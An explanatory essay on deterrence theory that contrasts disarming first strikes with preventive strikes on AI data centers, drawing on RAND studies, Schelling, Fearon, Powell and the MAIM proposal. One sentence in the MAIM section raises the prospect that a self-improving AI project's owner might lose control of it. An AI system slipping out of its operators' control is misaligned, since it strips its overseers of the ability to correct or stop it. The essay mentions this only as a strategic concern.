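# Disarming first strikes and preventive strikes on AI compute: two different logics of attack

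## Two reasons to strike first

A first strike opens a conflict, before the other side has attacked. States have planned first strikes for two purposes. A disarming strike is meant to destroy the forces a rival would use to retaliate. A preventive strike is meant to delay a capability the attacker fears by destroying the reactor, factory or, in recent proposals, data center that would produce it. Strategists developed the theory of disarming strikes during the Cold War, for nuclear bombers and missiles, and writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed much of its vocabulary to discuss attacks on computing facilities. How much of the theory applies to those attacks depends on what the victim loses in each kind of strike.

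The bomber force that the United States planned for 1956 included about 1,600 medium bombers and reconnaissance versions of the same aircraft, and in peacetime most of the force would sit on 30 bases at home. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, a study by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) calculated that a single mass Soviet raid with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers. With adequate warning, the loss fell below 20 percent, because crews could fly the aircraft away before the bombs arrived. These bombers were a large part of what the United States would have used to retaliate, so a raid without adequate warning would have left it little to retaliate with.

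Now suppose a state bombs a data center where a rival is three months into training an AI model. The strike destroys the chips and delays the model, possibly by a long time. But the rival still has its submarines, missiles and aircraft, and unless its armed forces depended on that data center, its government can order them to retaliate the same day.

### First strike and second strike

Nuclear strategists use "first strike" in a narrower sense than everyday speech does, to mean an attack on the other side's retaliatory force, meaning the weapons, crews, bases and communications it would use to strike back. A clearer term is "disarming first strike", an attack that destroys so much of this force that the other side can't retaliate or can do only as much damage as the attacker can bear. Countries protect themselves against this with a second-strike capability, which RAND's *On the Value of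 Overseas Bases* defines as the ability to strike back even after a well-coordinated surprise attack. To deter an attack, the retaliation must also do more damage than the attacker would accept.

The same aircraft can serve for striking first or for striking second, which makes it tempting to judge deterrence by counting aircraft. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that the count before an attack reveals very little. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that only an insane adventurer would attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even from behind an arsenal of ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, the chance of any one of them surviving the attack directed at it would be about one in a million. And survival is only one of six hurdles. A retaliatory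 force has to

- operate safely and affordably through years of peace,
- survive the attack,
- receive a decision to retaliate,
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel,
- get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles,
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A disarming first strike does not need to destroy every aircraft. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) analyzed a hypothetical raid by some 500 Soviet heavy bombers in 1961. On favorable assumptions, American radar detected the raid an average of more than four hours before the bombers reached their targets, and most of the American aircraft survived the first wave. But only 12 percent took off ready for combat. The others lacked fuel, crews or working equipment, and a follow-up raid could hit them before these problems were fixed. The report warned that an enemy who strikes first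 "may also strike second". When both sides' forces are this exposed, each has reason to fear that the other will rush to attack, a problem known as crisis instability.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

A disarming strike is defined by its effect, whereas "preemptive" and "preventive" describe a motive. Karl Mueller of RAND separates the two motives in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A preemptive attacker believes its adversary is about to attack and wants to strike first. A preventive attacker may not expect an attack, but it would rather fight now than later because it expects its rival to grow stronger and leave it in a worse position. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the standard example of preemption, and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a standard example of prevention.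 Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack loosely, as any use of force, or of related means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat. Preventive *war* is narrower, because the state chooses to fight the whole war now. A state could raid a single data center as a preventive attack without wanting a war of any size. "Preventive denial strike" is a useful name for this limited kind of attack, which aims to delay or deny a capability and does not target the rival's means of retaliation.

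An attack's motive and effect can combine in more than one way. If the United States had destroyed the small Soviet nuclear arsenal around 1950, as some Americans urged, the attack would have been disarming in effect and preventive in motive. An army that sees an invasion coming may preempt it by hitting bridges and fuel depots without disarming the enemy. People have also long used these words loosely. RAND's 1956 report mentions an argument, current at the time, for "pre-emptive" action to counter growing Soviet offensive power, though countering a rival's growing power is a preventive motive.

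This mistake is even easier to make with AI, because a capability can be imminent when an attack is not. If a rival's training run will finish on Friday, a government that wants to stop it has until then to act, and that deadline may produce as much haste as a military crisis. But the deadline is not evidence that the rival intends to attack once the run finishes. A strike on Thursday would be preventive, unless the government also had grounds to expect an attack.

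### Two meanings of "denial"

To deny a rival a capability is to keep the rival from getting it, for instance by bombing the place where the rival is building it. Deterrence by denial, by contrast, is practiced by the potential victim, who discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Mueller's list of measures for protecting AI projects includes active defenses, concealment, hardened sites, spare capacity and the means to rebuild. A government that buries its data centers is practicing deterrence by denial against a neighbor who may want to deny it a capability. Mueller suggests in passing that "defensive deterrence" would have been the better term. RAND's 1956 report uses "deny" in a third sense, to describe disarming the victim with a follow-up raid that denies it the chance to retaliate.

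The alternative to denial is deterrence by punishment, the threat of retaliation. It doesn't require defending the target, but the attacker has to believe the threat, and the victim has to know whom to punish. Mueller points out that denial has a weakness too, because it works only if attackers must spend or risk something to try. When they spend and risk almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success can make an attempt worthwhile, and some ways of attacking an AI project, such as hacking, take few resources. A data center that could withstand most missiles might deter a missile attack but do nothing to discourage a hundred hacking attempts.

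### Compute, training and weights

AI compute means the chips, data centers and power supply that developers use to train and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, machines run the model on enormous quantities of text or on practice tasks, score the results, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this many times. Training the largest models takes many thousands of closely connected chips and lasts weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to produce answers without changing them. A single copy needs far fewer chips than training did, and an operator can spread copies over many sites. Training and inference overlap, since modern training includes long stretches in which the model produces answers for grading, and many of the same chips can do either job.

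The most important fact for an attacker is that weights are data. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a drive that size fits in a coat pocket. Developers also save copies during training so that they don't lose the whole run to a hardware fault. Bombing halfway through training may therefore destroy only the machines needed to continue and the progress made since the last copy stored elsewhere. If training has already ended, bombing may not destroy the model at all, because the weights can survive even if every chip that produced them is destroyed.

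A state can use a model's weights only by running them on working chips, and the number of copies it can run depends on how many chips it still has. A strike on compute can thus reduce what a rival does with a model even if the strike fails to erase it.

### Why the question became practical

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that rival powers restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. They worry about a project that uses AI to improve AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human pace, and warn that its owner might gain a lasting monopoly on power or lose control of it. Their proposed responses escalate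 from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attacks on data centers or power plants, and then wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but say that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles and that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. If that is right, governments have to decide now what they would threaten and what they would protect. The idea has since moved closer to ordinary defense planning. In September 2026 the German technology site WinFuture, in *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), reported a proposal for targeted military strikes on data centers to stop China from reaching superintelligence, and linked it to Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A post on the Drudge Retort, *Former Obama Official*, by lee_the_agent (2026), describes the same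 proposal more cautiously, as a call for readiness drills that would extend to such strikes.

The distinction between "preventive" and "preemptive" matters because of the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage of a rival's project "preventive", but warn that a government-run superintelligence compound would be vulnerable to "preemptive" attack. Both would normally be preventive by Mueller's test.

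### Four questions that sort a strike

A government's label for its own attack is a poor guide to which kind it is, since "preemptive" sounds more lawful than "preventive". It is safer to ask what the strike destroys, what the victim can still do the next day, what the attacker feared, and how much time the attacker thought it had. All four answers differ between the two cases at the start, if the bomber raid is treated as the preemptive attack that Cold War planners dreaded.

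| | Bombers caught on their bases | Data center bombed during training |
|---|---|---|
| What does the strike destroy? | Aircraft, crews, bombs and fuel | Chips, buildings and power supply |
| What can the victim still do the next day? | Little against the attacker's homeland | Nearly everything its forces could do before |
| What did the attacker fear? | An attack on itself, soon | A stronger rival, later |
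| On what clock did it act? | Hours, or minutes once both sides have missiles | The months or years before the capability arrives |

The day after a strike, the important question is what the victim can still do, which may be much less than its surviving assets suggest. In RAND's imagined raid of 1961, most of the bombers survived but few could fight. An AI developer could similarly keep its model weights but have no hardware to run them on. It would lose the model's services, though, and whether the country needs any of those to retaliate depends on the case.

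How soon an attacker must strike depends partly on whether the target can get away. RAND's analysts stressed in 1956 that a strategic force, unlike a city, may be gone when the attack arrives. Surprise was therefore very valuable to the attacker, as a few hours of warning were to the defender. A data center can't move, so its attacker can wait for a convenient time, but a strike meant to stop a model from existing has to come before the finished weights leave the data center.

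The target of an attack doesn't reveal its purpose either, as the 2026 attacks on data centers show. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that came down near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the attacks took the sites offline and interrupted banking and payments. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. These attacks prove that data centers are vulnerable to drones. They are weak evidence about preventive strikes,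 because they took place in wars already under way and no report describes them as attempts to delay an AI model. Mueller anticipates such attacks. In a war over Taiwan, for example, either side might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or wear down its economy.

Some strikes have features of both kinds. A government might bomb another country's data center because it expects the AI in training there to eventually find its missile submarines, making a disarming first strike against it possible. The attack would be preventive, because it would destroy compute to stop a threat that is months or years away, and the victim could still retaliate immediately. But the government's motive would be the old fear of losing its own ability to strike back.

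## How a disarming first strike makes a crisis unstable

American planners first confronted the fear of losing their retaliatory force when deciding where to base bombers. RAND began its air-base study in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Force's staff. Wohlstetter and colleagues compared possible bases by their distance from the targets, from good entry points into Soviet defenses, from their own supplies, and from the places where a Soviet attack on them could start. These criteria conflicted because a base close enough to give American bombers a short flight to their Soviet targets was an equally short flight away for Soviet bombers.

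Wohlstetter estimated that by 1958 Soviet forces could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as they could across intercontinental distances, and with far less warning. The Air Force had already brought many of its bombers home and kept the overseas bases mainly for refueling. The move's only value was to make the same bombers harder to destroy on the ground, since it added no bombers and no range.

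An exposed force is dangerous even if the rival does not want war. Wohlstetter described deterrence as a matter of "comparative risks". Soviet leaders would weigh a surprise attack against what they expected to suffer by waiting, such as a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading through their satellite states, or an American attack. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, so Wohlstetter did not think the prospect of heavy losses would always deter its leaders from attacking if waiting looked worse. This comparison makes a crisis unstable because one of the risks of waiting is that the other side will strike first.

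### Why retaliation is hard to guarantee

If a force were certain to retaliate, a rival would have little reason to strike it first. No weapon of the late 1950s offered that certainty, because a design that helped clear one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles often made another harder. Missile submarines were hard to find, but orders might not reach them, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the command centers. Small missiles were easy to hide or move but had little room for the decoys that help a warhead get past defenses. The enemy's shelters could also reduce deaths from the weapons that arrived. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but if the city had good shelters, killing as many would take about 60.

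Spreading bombers over more bases was expensive, but it forced the attacker to send a bigger raid, which radar was more likely to spot. Wohlstetter put the five-year cost of a squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft at perhaps half a billion dollars, and the cost of a Soviet missile that could destroy it on the ground at perhaps $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker could destroy ten dollars' worth of bombers for each dollar it spent. Few bombers were safely in the air. According to congressional hearings in 1956, the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. It was widely believed that a third of the bombers were airborne and ready at any moment.

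Exposure also shortens the time a government has to decide. Bombers could take off on a doubtful warning and turn back unless they received an order to continue. Nobody could reliably recall a missile, so Wohlstetter expected governments to demand much clearer evidence before launching one. But a government with exposed missiles may lose them while it waits for that evidence.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

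Someone goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to. The example comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, by the economist Schelling (1980). In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) had already asked whether rational opponents could end up attacking each other this way. The worry was that even a small temptation to strike first would grow, because each side's fear of being attacked would give it a reason to attack, which would give the other side more to fear.

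Suppose in a simple game that two governments in a crisis each choose whether to wait or strike, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers in the game are invented and count only losses. In the exposed case, a surprise attack destroys most of the victim's forces, so the attacker suffers little retaliation. In the secure case, both sides have moved their weapons into submarines and strong shelters, where most would survive a surprise attack.

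| What happens | Result for a government with exposed forces on both sides | Result with secure forces on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes and the other waits | −2 | −9 |
| It waits and the other strikes | −10 | −10 |
| Both strike | −6 | −9.5 |

Neither government wants war, since even a successful surprise attack is worse than peace. Let *q* be the chance that the other side strikes. With exposed forces, a government expects to lose 10*q* if it waits and 2(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 2 + 4*q*, if it strikes. Striking has the smaller expected loss when 2 + 4*q* is less than 10*q*, which means *q* is greater than 1/3. So even a government that would never start a war for gain does better to attack once it puts the danger at more than one in three. With secure forces, the expected loss from striking is 9 + 0.5*q*, which is smaller than the loss from waiting only if *q*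 is above 18/19, or about 95 percent.

Schelling gave a general form of this rule, which compares the losses from two mistakes. With exposed forces, a government that attacks a rival who would have waited loses 2 more than it had to, and a government that waits for a rival who attacks loses 4 more than if it had struck too. Attacking therefore makes sense when the odds of being attacked are better than 2 to 4, a probability of 1/3. Secure forces raise the loss from a mistaken attack to 9 and reduce the loss from a mistaken wait to 0.5, so the odds have to be better than 9 to 0.5, a probability of about 95%.

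Schelling first concluded that fear of attack does not multiply. In his model, each player had a known chance of attacking against its own interest, through irrationality or a mistake. He set the value of peace at 1, of a successful surprise attack at 0.5, of simultaneous attack at 0 and of being surprised at −0.5. With these values, attacking makes sense only if the chance of being attacked exceeds one half. When each player had a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, both still did best to wait, so the chance of attack did not rise. When one player's chance was 80 percent, the other had to attack in self-defense, and the first, foreseeing this, attacked too. Worrying about the other's worries added nothing, because both players could see whether the original danger was large enough to justify an attack.

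That conclusion depends on both sides knowing the original danger and trusting each other to wait. Trust matters because mutual attack is also a stable outcome of the strike-or-wait game, even though mutual waiting is better. If each government is certain that the other will strike, neither gains by waiting alone.

### How false alarms restore the spiral

Schelling found that warning systems can bring the spiral back even among rational governments. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. With a given radar, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it grows more afraid of a surprise attack, it will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and starts acting on weaker evidence too.

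Whether this cycle settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose something raises one side's risk of a mistaken attack by one percentage point, and each side responds to any increase in the other's risk with an increase half as large. The increases shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 points and so on, and the two risks end up about 1.33 and 0.67 points higher than before. If each response is larger than the increase that provoked it, the increases grow until one side would rather attack than wait. Schelling noted that a more alert rival is harder to surprise, so attacking it gains less, which partly limits this escalation.

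Both sides would be safer if each waited longer to confirm an alarm before acting on it, but an agreement to do so is hard to check because no inspector can see how long a government would wait. Schelling thought governments could do better by changing things the other side can observe, for example by paying to improve the enemy's warning system or by giving up some of their own ability to achieve surprise.

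A side can even gain by giving up the ability to attack by surprise. In one of Schelling's cases, a player has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally and faces an opponent with a 60 percent chance of doing so. If the player can achieve surprise, attacking is worth 0.2 and waiting 0.12, so it attacks. The opponent expects this and attacks too, and both end with 0. If the player can't achieve surprise, it does better to wait. The opponent knows this, and the player ends with 0.08 instead of 0.

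In December 1961, Morton Halperin, who wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling that year, told a student group that both superpowers still depended mostly on aircraft, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat of War, Halperin Asserts* (1961). Because aircraft are vulnerable until they leave the ground, he said, each side needed to be able to fire quickly. A nation might feel compelled to attack when, had it waited a few more days, it would have learned that it didn't need to. Halperin proposed removing the incentive to strike first.

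### When no peaceful settlement holds

In the strike-or-wait game, both governments would keep the peace if each trusted the other to keep it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a worse case, in which each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise to keep one. Long acquaintance doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once may not live to retaliate. The truce fails because of a commitment problem, meaning that neither side can bind itself to a deal that both prefer to fighting.

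Fearon worked out when two states are in this position. Suppose that A and B are in a dispute over something worth 1 in total, such as a territory, and that the winner of a war takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*_f if it attacks first and *p*_s if B does. War costs the two states *c*_A and *c*_B, in the same units as the prize. A will leave B alone only if its peaceful share is at least *p*_f − *c*_A. B will leave A alone only if A's share is no more than *p*_s + *c*_B. No division satisfies both when

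*p*_f − *p*_s > *c*_A + *c*_B.

Without outside enforcement, no division of the territory can keep the peace if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of the territory's value. If A wins 70 percent of the time when it attacks and 30 percent when B does, and each side's losses from war equal 0.15 of the territory's value, A demands at least 0.55 of the territory and B will let it have no more than 0.45. If each side's losses are 0.25, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 will keep the peace.

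Secure nuclear forces matter here because they raise the right-hand side of the inequality, the two sides' combined losses from war. The difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so if those losses would be greater than the value of the whole prize, some division of the prize will hold, however large the advantage of surprise. A disarming strike weakens this protection by reducing the retaliation the attacker expects. However, Fearon pointed out that if going first only reduces a state's losses and leaves its chance of winning unchanged, the range of workable settlements narrows but doesn't disappear.

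Even when Fearon's condition holds, some deals are better for both sides than war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, stressed that such deals always exist, because fighting destroys something the two sides could have shared. They can still fail, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. In Powell's version, striking first adds *f* to a state's chance of winning, being attacked subtracts *f*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. No settlement holds if 2*f*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If *f* is 0.2, bargaining fails when war would destroy 20% of the prize but can succeed when it would destroy 30%.

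Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage alone explains any real war. Many European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. They began to worry about who would move first only late in the crisis, and even then they saw political disadvantages in going first. Fearon thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse. It leaves fewer workable settlements, so a bluff or a misjudgment is more likely to rule them all out.

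Fearon also doubted that wars start when each side would have waited if it had known the other would wait. He argued that two governments should be able to solve that problem by talking. This is a good objection to the idea that suspicion alone can escalate into war. It is weaker against Schelling's false alarms, where both governments may sincerely prefer peace and one attacks because it misreads its radar.

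### Counting the weapons that survive

Whether an attack looks tolerable depends heavily on how much of the victim's force the attacker expects to survive. Suppose the victim has 100 missile launchers and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 38,000, and the chance that at least five survive is about 98 percent. An attacker that can't accept even five nuclear explosions on its cities would be foolish to attack. If the victim had only ten launchers, one would survive on average, and there would be about a 35 percent chance that none would.

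However, it is a strong assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', because launchers may share a command center, a radio link or a design flaw. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of preventing any order from getting through, the chance of no retaliation is at least 5 percent, however many launchers survive. A disarming strike may therefore succeed by blocking orders to a force it could not destroy, which is why Wohlstetter's hurdle of making and communicating the decision to retaliate matters so much.

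The arithmetic also explains why fewer weapons may not mean more safety. Schelling imagined a country that needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and an enemy whose missiles each had an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country had 200 missiles, the enemy would need slightly more than 200 to get the survivors below 100. If it had 400, the enemy would need more than 800, and if it had 800, more than 2,400. Each time the country doubled its force, the enemy needed about one more missile for every missile it attacked. Three decades later, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) studied the actual American and Soviet forces and found no undue instability. But it warned that simply cutting numbers might create some, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more.

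In 1989 Kent and Thaler published an index that compares what each superpower would lose by striking first with what it would lose by striking second. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, which sets out their method, describes stability as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first. In the strike-or-wait game, a government with exposed forces loses 2 by going first and 10 by going second, a ratio of 0.2. With secure forces the ratio is 0.9. A ratio near 1 means that a government gains little by striking first. The ratio doesn't include the chance of being attacked, so a low ratio doesn't predict war. A government with a ratio of 0.2 still does best to wait if it has no reason to expect an attack.

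Defenses can lower the ratio even though they harm no one directly. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged stability robust at the time but concluded that nationwide missile defenses would generally erode it if either superpower built them against the other. If an enemy fires 100 missiles at a country whose defense stops 80 percent of them, 20 get through. If that country has already reduced the enemy's force to ten with a first strike, only two get through, and it might accept that level of retaliation.

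Putting many warheads on one missile has a similar effect, because an attacker can destroy them all with one or two of its own warheads. The American government has treated this as a question of stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review. Most concerned measures, such as removing multiple warheads from land-based missiles, that were described there as reducing the incentive to strike first.

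### Why a rival's security can be reassuring

Schelling argued that the balance between two nuclear powers is stable only when neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back by attacking first. This implies, perverse as it sounds, that a missile that can hit only cities is less provocative than one accurate enough to hit other missiles, because it can't disarm anyone and its owner gains nothing by firing it early. Defending bombers also differs from defending cities, because saving a large part of the bomber force may be enough to prevent the attack, while an even chance of survival is discouraging for Chicago.

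Schelling applied the same reasoning to the other side's weapons. If the United States did not intend to strike first, it should welcome Soviet submarines that it could not find, since a Soviet government that trusted its submarines would have one less reason to strike out of fear. The US Navy still had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet navy found a way first, but Schelling hoped that both would fail. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) attributed much of a recent change in thinking about arms control to the new attention to surprise attack.

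A stable nuclear balance may make smaller wars look safer, so crisis stability does not guarantee peace. Schelling also argued that the danger of an accidental nuclear war can itself discourage aggression, because a country that starts a crisis exposes itself to a risk that neither side fully controls. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) supports this with a model in which each side's incentive to strike first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. In the model, nuclear instability makes conventional war much less likely.

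### When backing down is possible

The strike-or-wait game leaves out the option to give in, which governments in a crisis often have. It may also overstate how decisive the first-strike advantage is. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. Powell concluded that the usual theory focuses too narrowly on this advantage, which is only one of several factors that interact to produce stability.

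Adding a third choice to the strike-or-wait game shows how a crisis can stay stable. Suppose that either government can concede the dispute for a loss of 3, and that this ends the danger. A government with exposed forces does best to wait if the chance of being attacked is below 30 percent, and to concede if it is higher. Striking is never its best choice, because striking becomes better than waiting only when that chance exceeds 1/3, and by then the loss from striking is already about 3.33, more than the loss from conceding. Its rival can work this out too, and so has no reason to strike out of fear. Neither government strikes, even though going first is still much better than going second.

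Striking can become the best choice only if the loss from conceding is greater than 3.33. With secure forces this threshold is about 9.5, so even a government facing a humiliating defeat would rather concede than attack.

Powell's objection does not remove the danger. A government may expect to lose power, or its country's independence, if it gives in. Its rival may not believe the concession, or may use it to demand more. Schelling noted that backing down is especially hard when it means accepting a moment of military weakness, such as by sending bomber crews home while the other side's crews stay on alert. If a warning system indicates that missiles are already on their way, there is no time to concede anything. Leaders also may not calculate in this way. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, approached the problem through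 models of how people decide. Even a leader who does calculate may become convinced that the other side is certain to attack. In the game, that belief sets *q* to 1, and waiting is then no longer the better choice, even with secure forces.

### What the logic requires

Fear of a first strike can cause a war in this way only if the strike would remove much of the victim's ability to retaliate, and the victim would risk losing that ability by waiting. If its weapons can survive an attack, it can take time to find out whether one is really happening.

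Timing and beliefs matter as much as the weapons. A government has reason to strike first only if it thinks an attack is likely enough to justify doing so, and expects the attack before it can disperse its forces, check the warning or reach a settlement. It must also believe that giving in would be worse than striking, or would not keep it safe. Even if only one side's forces are exposed, that side may strike early for fear of losing them, and the stronger side, expecting this, has a reason to strike even earlier. But at least one side must have forces that it could use now and might lose in an attack. A data center counts as part of those forces only if its owner needs it to retaliate.

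## How a shift in power produces a preventive strike

A government may attack a rival that is not yet a danger to it. In 1914 German military leaders were confident that they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a two-front war against Russia and its ally France. *Preventive War* (Levy, 2011) uses cases like this one to study prevention as a strategy rather than a type of war, because most wars have several causes and Levy could think of none in which the preventive motive alone was sufficient.

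Even when power is about to shift, some deals are better for both sides than war, so the shift alone doesn't explain an attack. Fearon explained why two governments that expect the same shift may still fail to agree on such a deal.

### A promise the rising state can't keep

In 1914 Russia might have liked to promise not to use its growing army to push so hard in the Balkans that Austria-Hungary, Germany's neighbor and ally, fell apart. Fearon thought such a promise was not worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into that policy whether or not it wanted to conquer anybody.

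Russia's commitment problem concerned strength it did not yet have, while the two gunslingers' concerned what each could already do.

Contrary to the usual account, Fearon argued that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and that it may attack even if it is sure its rival never will. The United States fought Iraq over Kuwait to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could drive a hard bargain with countries that depended on that oil. It did not expect Iraq to invade America, even if Iraq went on to take Saudi Arabia. Levy's longer list of fears includes having to fight later under worse conditions. Fearon's narrower version matters for AI because it does not assume that the leading country would use its AI to start a war.

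A shift in power can produce a preventive strike even when the two governments understand each other. Each may know exactly what the other wants and that the other would like to avoid a war. The side that becomes stronger will still have a reason to ask for more once it can.

### The two-period case

A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. Let A be the declining state and B the rising one. They are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as influence over a region, which yields benefits every year. A discount factor *d* measures how much they care about the future, so that this year's benefits are worth 1 − *d* and those of all later years together are worth *d*. (Here *d* does not measure how much a war destroys.) A would win a war with probability *p*_1 this year and only *p*_2 from next year on. The winner keeps everything permanently, and war reduces the two states' payoffs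 by *c*_A and *c*_B, measured as shares of what is at stake when they fight.

1. If A fights now, it can expect *p*_1 − *c*_A.
2. If A waits, the most that B can give it this year is all of this year's benefits, worth 1 − *d*.
3. From next year, B could get 1 − *p*_2 − *c*_B by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves A at most *p*_2 + *c*_B of the later benefits, which is worth *d*(*p*_2 + *c*_B) today.

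A will fight if the first amount is greater than the other two together, which means

*p*_1 − *d* *p*_2 > (1 − *d*) + *c*_A + *d* *c*_B.

The reasoning follows a general condition from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining fails when the shift in power in a single period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

If *p*_1 = 0.6, *p*_2 = 0.1, *d* = 0.95 and each state's war costs are 0.1, the left side is 0.505 and the right side is 0.245, so A fights. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A. Waiting is worth at most 0.24, even if B hands over everything it has this year, because one year's benefits are only 5 percent of the total. The two states lose a combined 0.2 in a war they could avoid if B could make a binding promise.

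Now suppose that B can hurt A badly even while losing, and *c*_A rises to 0.5. The left side is still 0.505, but the right side is now 0.645. Fighting is worth only 0.1 to A, less than the 0.24 that B can offer, so the two can settle. With the other numbers unchanged, a settlement becomes possible when *c*_A reaches 0.36. B's weapons can have this effect even if B would lose the war, because retaliation that survives the attack enters the inequality as a cost to the attacker.

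This is a best case for peace, because it assumes that B will later be as generous as it can credibly promise to be. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands and leaves the other side just enough to keep it from fighting. If *c*_A is 0.5, A would lose more from a later war than it could expect to win, so B could take everything from next year on. Waiting would then be worth only 0.05 to A, while fighting now would be worth 0.1, so A would fight. Under these assumptions, A stays at peace only if *c*_A exceeds 0.55. The prospect of retaliation discourages A from attacking now, but it would also let B demand more later, which makes waiting worse for A.

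Whether A fights depends heavily on how fast power shifts. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in equal steps over ten years. B can leave A all the benefits for those ten years and a fifth of them afterwards, which is worth about 0.52 to A today, compared with 0.5 from fighting. If the fall takes five years, A gets all the benefits for only those five years, so the offer is worth 0.38 and A fights.

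B can also keep the peace by growing less. In the example with a single sudden drop, B would have to leave A with about a 0.37 chance of winning later, instead of 0.1. Fearon pointed out a similar practice in classical European diplomacy, where the great powers expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes it did. A also has a commitment problem, since it would not need to strike now if it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept B's increased demands.

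When *d* is close to 1, the inequality becomes *p*_1 − *p*_2 > *c*_A + *c*_B. This has the same form as Fearon's condition for a first-strike advantage, and Powell argued that the same mechanism is at work in both. But Fearon's condition compares attacks by different sides on the same day, while this one compares attacks by the same side on different dates. A first-strike advantage gives both sides a reason to attack, whereas a coming shift in power gives one only to the side that is losing ground, since the other prefers to wait. The remedies also differ. If B puts its missiles in submarines, it removes the advantage of surprise but keeps growing, so the submarines help against a preventive strike only by making an attack on B more costly.

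### Why most declining states don't attack

The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and Fearon quotes him to show how common the motive is. Yet Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons. So the motive must often be too weak to lead to war, or the alternatives to war must be good enough.

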